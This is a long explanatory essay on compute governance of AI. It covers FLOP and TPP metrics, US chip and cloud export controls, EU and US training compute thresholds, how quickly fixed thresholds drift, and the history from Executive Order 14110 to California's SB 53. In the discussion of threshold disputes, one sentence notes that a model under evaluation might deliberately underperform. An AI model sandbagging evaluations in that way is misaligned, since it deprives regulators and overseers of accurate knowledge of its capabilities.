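# Whether separate AI compute rules can become one regime that keeps pace with frontier development

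## What compute rules are and what joining them into one regime would mean

In AI policy, compute means the computing power that developers use to train or run an AI model, and the chips that supply it. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022, and in November 2026 it extended these controls to computing power that customers rent from data centres abroad. The European Union attaches legal duties to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Different bodies wrote these rules for different purposes and in different units.

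A compute regime would be a set of such rules with compatible definitions, an authority to run them, an update rule (a procedure or formula for changing a limit) and a means of checking compliance. It could be one statute or several compatible ones. Experts disagree about whether governments should build one and whether they could keep it current as chips, algorithms and models change.

### Why governments regulate compute

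An AI developer needs data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is the easiest of these to govern. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power, so it is hard to hide. Chips are physical goods, so a government can keep them from a buyer, whereas datasets and code are much harder to recall once copies have spread. Compute is also easy to measure by counting chips and looking up their speeds. Very few firms are involved in making the chips. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90 per cent of the contract market for the most advanced chips, and the Dutch firm ASML was the only maker of the lithography machines TSMC depends on. A few years later, Nvidia had more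 than 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics chips. Those shares may have changed since.

Regulators can also use training compute as a rough indicator of a model's capability. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) point to scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's prediction errors fall as training compute rises, and lower error tends to come with greater capability. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and a cloud company can confirm it without seeing the model's design. But compute is only loosely linked to danger. A small model built for a narrow military or biological purpose may do more harm than a huge chatbot, and Sastry and colleagues accept that compute rules will miss it.

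### FLOP and TPP

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step, and the total number in a training run measures the run's size. In Heim and Koessler's example, an Nvidia A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week, so a thousand of them running for ten weeks would perform 1.9 × 10^24. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares a training run's total to the distance a car has travelled, which would make a chip's operations per second the car's speed.

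Export controls apply to chips, which are measured by speed rather than by a total amount of computation. The US measure is total processing performance, or TPP. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* explains it as listed processing speed times the bit length of the operation, excluding sparsity, a feature that raises the advertised speed by skipping zeros. Speed is counted in trillions of operations per second, so a chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 1,000 × 16 = 16,000. If it runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, the result is the same. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) estimates that about 750 Nvidia H100s, which are widely used AI chips, have an aggregate TPP (the sum of their individual TPPs) of 12,000,000, or roughly 16,000 each.

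Converting TPP into FLOP requires knowing how long the chips run. A group with 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, working on 16-bit numbers at peak speed without a break, would need about 154 days to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's limit, and more than four years to perform 10^26. Real training runs fall short of peak speed and would take longer. So a limit on chips and a limit on training runs can catch quite different companies, even when both work as intended.

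There is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long stage in which a model learns from broad data. The EU's AI Act also counts compute used for synthetic data and fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower material. Heim and Koessler object that scaling laws describe only pre-training and that fine-tuning usually adds around one per cent, a figure that reflects the methods of 2024. They also report that improvements after pre-training can raise a model's abilities as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. The second figure seems to me more troubling for a threshold, because if a little extra compute can improve a model that much, neither way of counting will reflect the improvement.

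### Four kinds of rule

A training compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. These duties include notifying the government and testing the model. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, set a threshold at 10^26, and the EU's is 10^25. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds as an easy first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. They would then use evaluations of what the model can do to choose safeguards.

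Controls on chip sales apply before anyone trains a model. A government sets a performance limit, and exporters need a licence to send chips above it to certain countries. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs these controls. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives their purpose as limiting China's military modernisation and surveillance, which differs from the safety concerns behind the thresholds.

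Controls on rented compute address a gap in the sales controls. Companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS guidance that a firm providing computing capacity ships nothing to the user and so falls outside export rules. Under BIS's November 2026 rule, however, suppliers need a licence if they know that covered chips will go to a data centre giving companies headquartered in China access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out. This is an end-use control, meaning that the licence requirement depends on how the chips will be used, whatever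 country they go to.

The remaining kind of rule covers tracking chips after sale. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress in April 2026, would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations, according to *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*, a 2026 comment from the London policy institute Chatham House. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts twenty technical mechanisms by readiness. Cloud companies' billing records are usable today, but tamper-resistant meters that count operations on the chip still need years of research.

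### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Each of these rules fixes a number or a category on a particular day, but the technology keeps changing. Legal scholars call this mismatch the pacing problem, which is also the subtitle of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert. In his chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), Gary Marchant argues that technology is accelerating while legislatures, agencies and courts are, if anything, slowing down. Because each change in the law can take years, some problems fall under rules that no longer fit them and others under no rules at all.

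One of Marchant's examples, which the volume's introduction retells, comes from clean-air law but fits compute limits rather well. The US Congress tied clean-air requirements to ozone standards without allowing for those standards to change. The same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to revise the standards periodically, so the drafters could have foreseen the problem. Marchant's remedies include faster rule-making, mandatory periodic reviews and sunset clauses, under which a rule lapses unless lawmakers renew it.

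Regulators of a new technology face a problem of knowledge as well as speed. In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) called this the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, a government could still change its course but knows too little about the harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, the technology has become part of the economy, and controlling it is slow and costly. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), a Technology Liberation Front post, quotes his summary, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," and treats the dilemma as, in a sense, a restatement of the pacing problem. I think the two problems are different, because a regulator who could rewrite a compute threshold overnight would have no pacing problem but still wouldn't know what number to set.

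Heim and Koessler show that it is unclear even whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which argues for lowering the threshold. But it should rise if experience shows that the models above it are mostly harmless, or if cheaper computing lets small firms train models that exceed it.

Hardware controls illustrate the dilemma's risk of acting too late. Ansari cites estimates that on-chip controls would take leading chip firms 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough to matter. He estimates that the period in which chip-making is concentrated enough to impose these controls will last about as long. A government that waits for proof of harm before ordering the work may find that the chip makers it could once have pressured no longer control the market.

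### The case for one regime

Gaps between rules are the most obvious reason to join them. Chinese companies, for example, could rent chips that they could not buy. Treaties have had similar problems. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) gives the example of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer but encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons as substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. Hydrofluorocarbons are potent greenhouse gases, so two bodies of environmental law worked against each other for decades because no authority oversaw both. On this argument, a single body can settle such conflicts and spare governments the cost of staffing several institutions with the same scarce experts.

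Shared definitions would also help the companies. When BIS asked for comments on its 2022 chip rule, one commenter complained that only a small group of people who knew both export law and semiconductors could fully understand it, and that other firms would turn away lawful trade to be safe. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculations. That complaint was about a single agency's rule, but a company that trains models in Europe, rents out chips in Asia and buys hardware from the United States has several sets of definitions to follow and would benefit from predictable duties.

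Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who also worked on Sastry and colleagues' paper, has proposed one of the more ambitious joined systems. As Ansari summarises it, Belfield wants four interlocking institutions: domestic regulation scaled to compute, an International AI Agency modelled on the UN's nuclear inspectorate, a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies to develop frontier AI. These would form one regime because they depend on each other, though no single office would be in charge of everything. The plan would require far more agreement between states than any existing compute rule does.

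Even if states agree on one definition, any mistake in it will affect every rule that uses it. If every rule counts training compute in the same way and developers find a method that escapes the count, none of the rules will cover it.

### The case for separate measures

Separate measures are usually quicker to adopt than a single regime. Cihon and colleagues note that the Kyoto Protocol on climate took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, nineteen countries agreed on tariff cuts in eight months, while the trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months. A US agency acting alone can move at once by issuing an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. BIS defended this procedure in 2023 by saying that a six-month delay to its 2022 rule would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment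 and parts.

Kyoto and the tariff rounds show that agreement among many states is slow, but they are little evidence of how slow it would be to join rules inside one government. In the US, BIS already controls both the sale of chips and, since November 2026, their rental. The speed argument is therefore strong against a world authority but much weaker against a common set of definitions in US law.

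Variety also lets governments learn from each other. The EU has a fixed threshold, while Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. Ansari observes that the British approach avoids an outdated threshold but depends on companies continuing to volunteer. Using both approaches will show which weakness matters more, and if one fails, the other will still be in place. Cihon and colleagues warn that a central institution gives lobbyists a single target, and that its public failure could discredit better proposals for years. But they add that powerful interests also benefit from having many forums, since they can afford to send people to all of them.

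In April 2026, Chatham House argued that the United States and its partners should "govern through layers" because chips are no longer a dependable chokepoint. Smuggling is reportedly widespread, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used more efficient methods to build competitive models at low cost. Chatham House therefore suggests adding compute thresholds, limits on queries to trained models, and identity checks on cloud users of frontier systems. An adversary might get round one of these measures but would find it much harder to get round all three at once.

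I find this persuasive as an argument against relying on chips alone, but less so as an argument for leaving the layers separate. Chatham House itself says the layers need a shared architecture and alliances to bind them, because circumvention tends to happen in the gaps between national regimes. The layers also have to fail independently, since two rules that rely on the same false figure offer little more protection than one. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of verifying them.

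A joined regime need not be rigid. Cihon and colleagues think brittleness depends far more on a regime's design than on centralisation itself. They suggest protections, including sunset clauses and periodic renegotiation, that overlap with Marchant's. They also think that locking in a bad central structure could be worse than fragmentation.

### Five tests

Much of this disagreement is about features that readers can look for in an actual rule. The five tests here are original to this reference. Passing one test can make another harder to pass. For example, wider coverage may increase the number of parties that must consent to an update.

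1. Do the rules share units and definitions? Limits on chips and limits on training runs should be convertible under stated assumptions, and "training" should cover the same stages of work in each.
2. Do they cover training and inference, on owned and rented chips alike? Inference compute is what a trained model uses when it runs. For a widely used system it can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.
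3. Is there an authority able to act? It needs legal power over whoever holds the chips or the model, and enough staff and political backing to use that power.
4. Is the update rule faster than the drift? Drift is the change in what a fixed number catches as algorithms, chips and training methods improve. A power to amend the number counts for little if using it takes longer than the number stays meaningful.
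5. Can someone other than the company check compliance? A cloud provider's records, an inspection or a meter on the chip might do, provided that the company cannot simply alter the result.

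## How fast a fixed compute limit goes out of date

A training compute threshold can go out of date because developers learn to reach a given capability with less compute and because they put more compute into their largest models each year. Let *a* be the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year, and *g* the factor by which the compute used in the largest training runs grows. If *a* is 3 and a model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train last year, developers can train an equally capable one this year with 3 × 10^24. If *g* is 5 and this year's largest run uses 10^26, next year's will use 5 × 10^26.

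### Two corrections in opposite directions

Suppose legislators choose a threshold, T0, because a model needs about that much training compute to have some dangerous capability. After t years, developers need only T0/a^t for the same capability, where a is the factor by which the required compute falls each year. The threshold has to fall to that level to keep covering models with the capability.

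Now suppose they choose T0 because only the few largest models exceed it, and they want regulators to examine just those. After t years the largest runs are g^t times as big, so the threshold has to rise to T0 × g^t to stay in the same proportion to them.

With a threshold of 10^25, *a* at 3 and *g* at 5, the correction for capability gives about 1.1 × 10^24 after two years, while the correction for the frontier gives 2.5 × 10^26. The results differ by a factor of 225, and that factor, (*a* × *g*)^*t*, grows every year. If nobody changes the threshold, it becomes too high for tracking capability and too low for tracking the frontier. An agency therefore cannot follow a legal requirement to keep its threshold up to date unless the law specifies what the threshold is for.

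Legislators may also have other purposes, such as sparing small firms. Heim and Koessler report that the amount of computing a dollar buys on machine-learning chips has doubled every 2.1 years, or grown about 1.4-fold a year. A threshold meant to exempt everyone below a fixed training budget would therefore have to rise about 2.7-fold in three years, much less than one that follows the frontier. Better algorithms add to the conflict between purposes because they let start-ups and academics reach a given capability with less compute, so a threshold lowered to keep covering that capability would burden them.

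Even a government that cares only about danger might not need to lower its threshold all the way to T0/a^t. Heim and Koessler treat that value as the lowest a threshold could need to go, since a capability that is dangerous today may be less so once society has built defences against it. The capability could also turn out to help defenders more than attackers.

Recommendations for a new threshold usually assume one of these purposes. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues would raise the EU's threshold tenfold, to 10^26, which equals about 17 months of growth at a *g* of 5. The increase makes sense if the threshold is meant to track the frontier. If it is meant to keep covering models with the capabilities that first worried legislators, raising it makes sense only if those capabilities have proved harmless.

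### How quickly algorithms improve

The best-known estimate of *a* is about 3, from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues. Its data covered pre-training from 2012 to 2023, according to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives a similar figure from research of that period, finding that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling the training budget every nine months, or multiplying it by about 2.5 each year. Both figures predate most of the recent gains from post-training, so they are best read as historical estimates.

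*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a newer estimate. The researchers work at the research organisation Epoch AI and at Google DeepMind, which funded the work. They faced the problem that no single benchmark can compare AI models released several years apart, because newer models score close to full marks on old tests and older models score nothing on new ones.

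They got round this by putting models and benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that a model's score depends on its capability, C, minus the benchmark's difficulty, D:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100 per cent, and α sets how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. The researchers fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because many models had taken several of the same tests, the researchers could also compare models that had no test in common. The fit put GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's, on its high setting, at 2.65.

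The next step was to separate better algorithms from bigger training runs, which tend to arrive together. The researchers wrote capability as

C = k log F + b

where F is training compute, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they looked at families of models that Meta had trained with the same methods at different sizes (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1), so that differences within a family came from compute alone. The average was 0.168. They then found that b had risen by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. If C stays the same while b rises by 0.297, the compute required falls by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), which is about 6.

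The estimate of 6 is very uncertain. Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, a small error in it changes the answer a great deal. Taken separately, the three model families give yearly factors of about 5, 4 and 20, and statistical error widens the range to between 1, meaning no progress, and 50. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of LLaMA 3.1's much higher figure, which they could not explain, but they had no strong reason to leave it out. They also lacked the data to test their assumption that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute at every scale. If savings are larger in big training runs, 6 will be too low for the models that thresholds are meant to catch.

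MIRI's post measures something slightly different, which it calls catch-up progress. This is how quickly the compute needed to match an already achieved level of capability falls. The post combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores from the Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmarks run by the firm Artificial Analysis. For each level of capability, it takes the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, and draws a line through them. The slope of the line gives a rate of progress at that level.

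The median slope implies that the compute requirement falls by a factor of 16 a year, halving every 2.9 months. A weighted average gives a factor of about 60, but the author chose the weights subjectively. Taking other research into account, the author expected a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. The two headline figures therefore understate the author's uncertainty.

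MIRI's figures differ from the older estimate of 3 partly because they include post-training and the older estimate does not. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, wrote in an online discussion that 3 is too low for catch-up progress. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available in less than a year, through open models that run on a personal computer. That would be surprising if the compute needed to match a frontier model fell only threefold a year.

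Both methods rely on benchmarks, which is a reason to discount the higher figures somewhat. If developers train small models to answer the kinds of questions used in benchmarks, the models will seem to have caught up more than they have.

For a threshold meant to keep catching a known capability, the relevant rate is the catch-up rate, because the regulator is worried about how soon later developers can match the first, perhaps with fewer precautions. A figure of 3 is probably too low for that purpose today, though nobody has shown that 16 is right.

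### How quickly the largest training runs grow

Estimates of *g* agree much more closely. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that the compute used to train notable and frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. Ansari repeats an estimate of a 350-million-fold increase over 13 years, or about 4.5-fold a year. The calculations here use *g* = 5, the top of the reported range.

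At that rate, an unamended threshold comes to cover a different class of models. In 2024, Heim and Koessler sorted thresholds by whether they cover models above, at or below the current frontier, and made each band one order of magnitude wide. When *g* is 5, the largest training runs grow by an order of magnitude in about 17 months. A threshold set above the frontier to warn of future models would therefore be at the frontier within a year and a half and below it a year and a half later. It would then apply to ordinary commercial models, which legislators may never have intended.

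Growth this fast may not last. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists training costs, chip supply, environmental impact and the difficulty of running so many processors in parallel as possible limits. It also shows that it is hard to predict when the growth will end. In 2018 researchers estimated that the trend could continue until between 2022 and 2028, but when the analysis was repeated in 2022 with more data, the estimate moved to between 2030 and 2040.

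GPT-5 has already broken the pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) finds that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to stay on the earlier trend, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the AI news site Transformer. Epoch AI expected training compute to rise again with the next model in the series.

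GPT-5 was nonetheless much more capable than GPT-4.5. Ho and colleagues place GPT-4.5 at 2.09 on their scale and GPT-5 at 2.65, a gap about as large as a year of progress at the frontier. The figure for *g* describes the largest training runs, but for a time in 2025 OpenAI's largest model was no longer its most capable, so a threshold pegged to the largest run would have tracked GPT-4.5 instead of GPT-5.

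### What a delay costs

The table shows how outdated a compute limit becomes if nobody changes it. The rows for *a* give the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls, and the last row gives the factor by which the largest runs grow.

| Yearly factor | After 6 months | After 18 months | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 3 | 1.7 | 5.2 | 27 |
| a = 6 | 2.4 | 14.7 | 216 |
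| a = 16 | 4 | 64 | 4,096 |
| g = 5 | 2.2 | 11.2 | 125 |

A six-month delay does limited damage at any of these rates. Over three years, the time governments took to negotiate the Kyoto Protocol, the drift is serious even at the lowest rate. A capability that took 10^26 FLOP at the start would take 3.7 × 10^24 three years later if *a* is 3, and 4.6 × 10^23 if it is 6. Heim and Koessler put the cost of renting chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP at roughly $7 million in 2024, using optimistic assumptions about price and excluding staff. At the same prices, the two smaller runs would cost about $2.6 million and $320,000, while a run at the 10^26 threshold would cost about $70 million.

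The bottom row for *a* is less certain, because MIRI's data cover about two years and a rate of 16 may not hold for three. If it did, the same capability would cost about $17,000 in rented computing, and a training compute threshold could no longer separate developers with that capability from those without it.

By the same formula, a regulator that wanted to keep the drift below a factor of two would have to revise a capability-tracking threshold about every seven and a half months if *a* is 3, every four and a half if it is 6, and every three if it is 16. It would have to revise a frontier-tracking threshold about every five months. Heim and Koessler, who wrote before the higher estimates of *a* appeared, recommended that regulators consider whether a threshold needs changing at least every couple of months. Few legislatures could act that often, so either an agency would need the power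 to amend the threshold or a formula would have to set it.

None of these figures applies directly to limits on hardware, which drift as chips get faster.

### What a count of training operations misses

Both formulas assume that training compute is the right thing to count. Developers can now raise a model's capability in several ways that add little or no training compute, and the resulting error does not show up in *a* or *g*.

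The largest omission is inference compute. A developer can have a model produce many answers and keep the best, or let it reason at length before it answers. Both methods use more compute for each question but leave the training total unchanged. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives an illustration in which a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 in one that uses heavy inference. The second model would fall below both the EU threshold and the old US one. Ansari reviews the EU's AI Act, the revoked US executive order and Britain's non-statutory approach, and finds that none of them imposes a duty tied to inference.

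This also means that regulators can't rely on a single check before release. A customer who pays for more inference can get better results from a model whose training ended long ago, and may need to do so for only a few valuable tasks. Someone looking for a single flaw in a bank's software, for example, could afford an extra cost per question that would be ruinous for a free chatbot.

Distillation is a second gap. A developer uses a large model, the teacher, to produce training material for a small one, the student, which then performs far better than its own training compute would suggest. Most of the computing went into the teacher, so a threshold that counts only the student's training misses it. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate for this reason. Their figure of 6 is a cleaner measure of algorithms as a result, but it omits one way real models fall below a threshold.

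The same thing happens more generally when developers build on existing models. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) points out that companies often release models between stages of training and others continue the training, so no one developer has the total compute figure. Some systems pass a task through several models in turn, and regulators have not said whether to add up the compute of all of them. Others, called mixtures of experts, use only part of the model for each question. Hooker recommends counting the whole model, since all of it contributes to performance, but notes that the rules she reviewed do not settle this. Training spread across many sites and owners would make compute even harder to count, because no single provider would see the whole run.

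Counting only the compute used to train a model also leaves out research. Epoch AI's review of 2025 cites media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users. A government would learn little about how quickly a company might make its next advance from the size of its last training run.

A law can close some of these gaps by saying how to count mixtures of experts, or by requiring developers to include the compute that produced their synthetic data. Better counting rules won't help with inference, because most of that computing happens after the developer reports its training total.

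### The dispute over thresholds

Hooker thinks these problems are likely to make compute thresholds fail in their present form. She objects mainly that compute is a poor guide to risk, and gives examples of small models that beat much larger ones. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 easily outperformed Falcon, which has 180 billion parameters. On one public leaderboard, the best scores among models of 13 billion parameters or fewer roughly doubled in two years, from about 39 to 77 per cent.

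These examples are slightly weaker evidence than they seem, because training compute depends on the amount of data as well as on the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A small model trained on a great deal of data can use more compute than its size suggests. Still, the leaderboard trend is hard to explain without large gains from better data and methods.

Hooker also doubts that anyone can say where a threshold belongs. Scaling laws predict how well a model will guess the next piece of text, not whether it can help someone make a weapon, and many of them are based on fewer than a hundred models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, which Heim wrote with Matteo Pistillo and two other colleagues, gives an example that supports her view. Early versions of GPT-3 could do almost no arithmetic, and the ability appeared rather suddenly at about 2 × 10^22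 FLOP. Hooker complains that governments never explained why they chose 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number. A compute threshold also treats two models with the same training compute as equally risky, even if only one has had safety training.

Heim and Koessler accept much of this. They call training compute "a very crude proxy" for risk, because compute predicts a model's errors, errors predict its capabilities, and capabilities predict its risks, each only loosely. But they argue that Hooker misjudges the purpose of thresholds, which is only to pick out models for evaluation. They compare this to the EU's Digital Services Act, which places further duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, although nobody thinks a platform becomes dangerous at exactly that size.

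They also argue that the alternatives are worse starting points. Regulators can evaluate a model's capabilities only once it exists in some form, and the tests are expensive. Developers can pick favourable tests, and a model might deliberately underperform. Training compute, by contrast, is known in advance and, in their view, hard to cheat on, because a developer who cuts it without improving its methods ends up with a worse model.

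*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* takes the same position, on the condition that a threshold comes with a way of updating it. Catching harmless models is acceptable in a first filter because later evaluations will clear them, but missing a dangerous model is not, since nobody will evaluate a model that falls below the line. As the largest runs grow, the filter catches more models than it needs to, which mostly adds paperwork. As algorithms improve, it starts to miss models that it was meant to catch. Heim and Koessler therefore have a good answer to the drift from *g*, but their defence depends on *a* being small or on someone lowering the threshold in time.

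They suggest that regulators allow a safety margin of about an order of magnitude for future improvements in post-training. This helps for a while, but if the margin had to absorb all algorithmic progress, it would last about two years with *a* at 3 and ten months with *a* at 16.

Evidence since 2024 favours Hooker's view that gains were shifting away from traditional training. Ho and colleagues find that every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, which uses extra inference to work through a problem. Heim and Koessler had expected any weakening of the link between compute and capability to be gradual, and thought post-training unlikely to let a model skip generations of scaling. GPT-5 fits poorly with that expectation. It also weakens their case for counting only pre-training, which rested partly on fine-tuning being such a small share of the total. Transformer's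 *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended thresholds by arguing that the frontier language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. That described the record fairly when the article appeared, but it is no longer a reliable rule.

The same evidence shows that capability still rises with training compute among models built by the same methods. Ho and colleagues could not have estimated k otherwise. They also calculate that better algorithms would raise capabilities by about 0.3 units a year if training compute stayed fixed, compared with actual frontier progress of 0.55 units a year. Larger training runs would then account for a little under half of the progress. A filter based on compute will probably still identify many of the models that deserve scrutiny, but regulators need another way to find the rest.

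### Thresholds that adjust themselves

Hooker proposes a threshold that moves automatically. Regulators would examine the top 5 to 10 per cent of each year's models, ranked on an index that combines compute with other measures. Governments already use relative limits like this. The EU, for example, defines the risk of poverty as an income below 60 per cent of the median, so the line rises with median income without anyone amending it. Heim and Koessler mention a simpler version, a threshold always set one order of magnitude below the largest training run. They would still let regulators override the threshold.

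Either design would deal with growth in *g*, and Hooker's would guarantee the regulator a steady supply of models to learn from. But a relative threshold does not track a fixed level of capability. Once enough newer models have overtaken a dangerous one, it drops out of the top tenth, even though it is just as dangerous and many more people can now build its equal. A percentile also depends on how many models there are. If developers release thousands of small ones, the top tenth includes more models and the cut-off falls, for reasons unrelated to risk. Developers would lose some certainty too, because a company planning a training run could not know whether its model would exceed the cut-off until its rivals had released theirs.

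A threshold that tracks capability would need a formula containing *a*. One candidate is effective compute, which multiplies a model's training compute by the gains from better algorithms since some reference date. On that measure, a training run of 10^25 operations counts for more with this year's methods than with last year's. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using effective compute for now. Researchers don't agree on which performance test should define the gains, or on when in a model's life to apply it, and outsiders would need access to a company's private methods to check the result.

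Using the range that Ho and colleagues give, a threshold of 10^25 should after one year be somewhere between 10^25 and 2 × 10^23. If a legislature went ahead anyway and chose a number in that span, a company could challenge it and find a published estimate to support the challenge. It is also difficult to detect a change in the rate of progress. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test whether their scale could detect a sudden doubling in the rate. It usually did so within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38 per cent of the simulations that contained no change. They recommend using it as a prompt for further investigation.

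Instead of estimating *a*, a regulator could test a sample of models from just below the threshold each year. If some of them have the capability the law was meant to cover, the threshold is too high. Evaluators would need access to these models, which the existing rule does not require developers to provide.

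## The 10^26 threshold in the United States, from executive order to state law

Several American instruments that otherwise differ a good deal use the same training compute threshold, 10^26 operations. President Biden set it in Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023. California and New York later wrote it into statute, and a bill in Congress uses it too.

### The 2023 order

The order required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were training, or intended to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. No publicly known model had been trained with that many, so the threshold worked as an early warning. Companies had to describe the training, explain how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and report the results of safety tests.

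Models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, had a threshold of 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order also required anyone with a cluster of linked machines in one data centre, capable in theory of 10^20 operations per second, to report it. For 16-bit operations, that is about 100,000 H100 chips, or an aggregate TPP of 1.6 billion. At peak speed, such a cluster could perform 10^26 operations in less than twelve days, so the model and cluster thresholds were fairly consistent.

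All these figures were provisional. The order required the Commerce Secretary to set the technical conditions and then update them regularly. As written, this was the most flexible update rule of any instrument in this section, because the Secretary could raise or lower every figure.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took more than ten months to propose a permanent reporting system. Its *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), published that September, would have required quarterly reports, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *BIS proposes new reporting requirements for advanced AI models and computing clusters*. BIS kept the 10^26 and 10^20 thresholds but raised the network speed that defined a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. This change to a secondary number was the only revision anyone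 proposed under the order's flexible update rule.

The reporting duty rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The order relied on separate emergency economic powers for its plan to identify foreign customers of US cloud companies (Federal Register, 2023). The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, argued that Biden had stretched the Act beyond its definition of national defence, since earlier presidents had used it for tangible supply and production crises. But the Act also lets the government survey industry for information, and reporting is much closer to a survey than to a command about what to build. No court settled the question. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, before BIS had finished its rule.

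Biden could set the threshold quickly, and Trump could abolish it just as quickly, because an executive order needs no vote in Congress. A statute is harder to repeal because legislators must vote on the change, but that also makes it harder to update.

### SB 1047 and the argument over compute alone

California's legislature used the same threshold in SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, while the federal order was still in force. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to build in a way to shut the model down, hire outside auditors every year and take reasonable care to prevent critical harms. From 2027, a state agency would have reset the compute threshold each year by regulation.

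Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. His first argument resembles Hooker's objection to compute thresholds.

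Newsom then sought advice from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, compares thresholds based on the developer's size, the resources used to make the model (including compute), the results of risk tests and the model's effects on the world. The experts considered compute the best of the resource measures but preferred to combine it with other measures for most purposes. They were doubtful about general tests of a developer's size. They also advised lawmakers to make it possible to change the threshold number, and to replace the measure itself if it stopped working.

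Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's next attempt, exactly a year after his veto. The law combines the same 10^26 threshold with a test of the developer's revenue, the kind of measure the experts had doubted. It does nothing about small models either, so Newsom's first objection to SB 1047 applies equally to SB 53.

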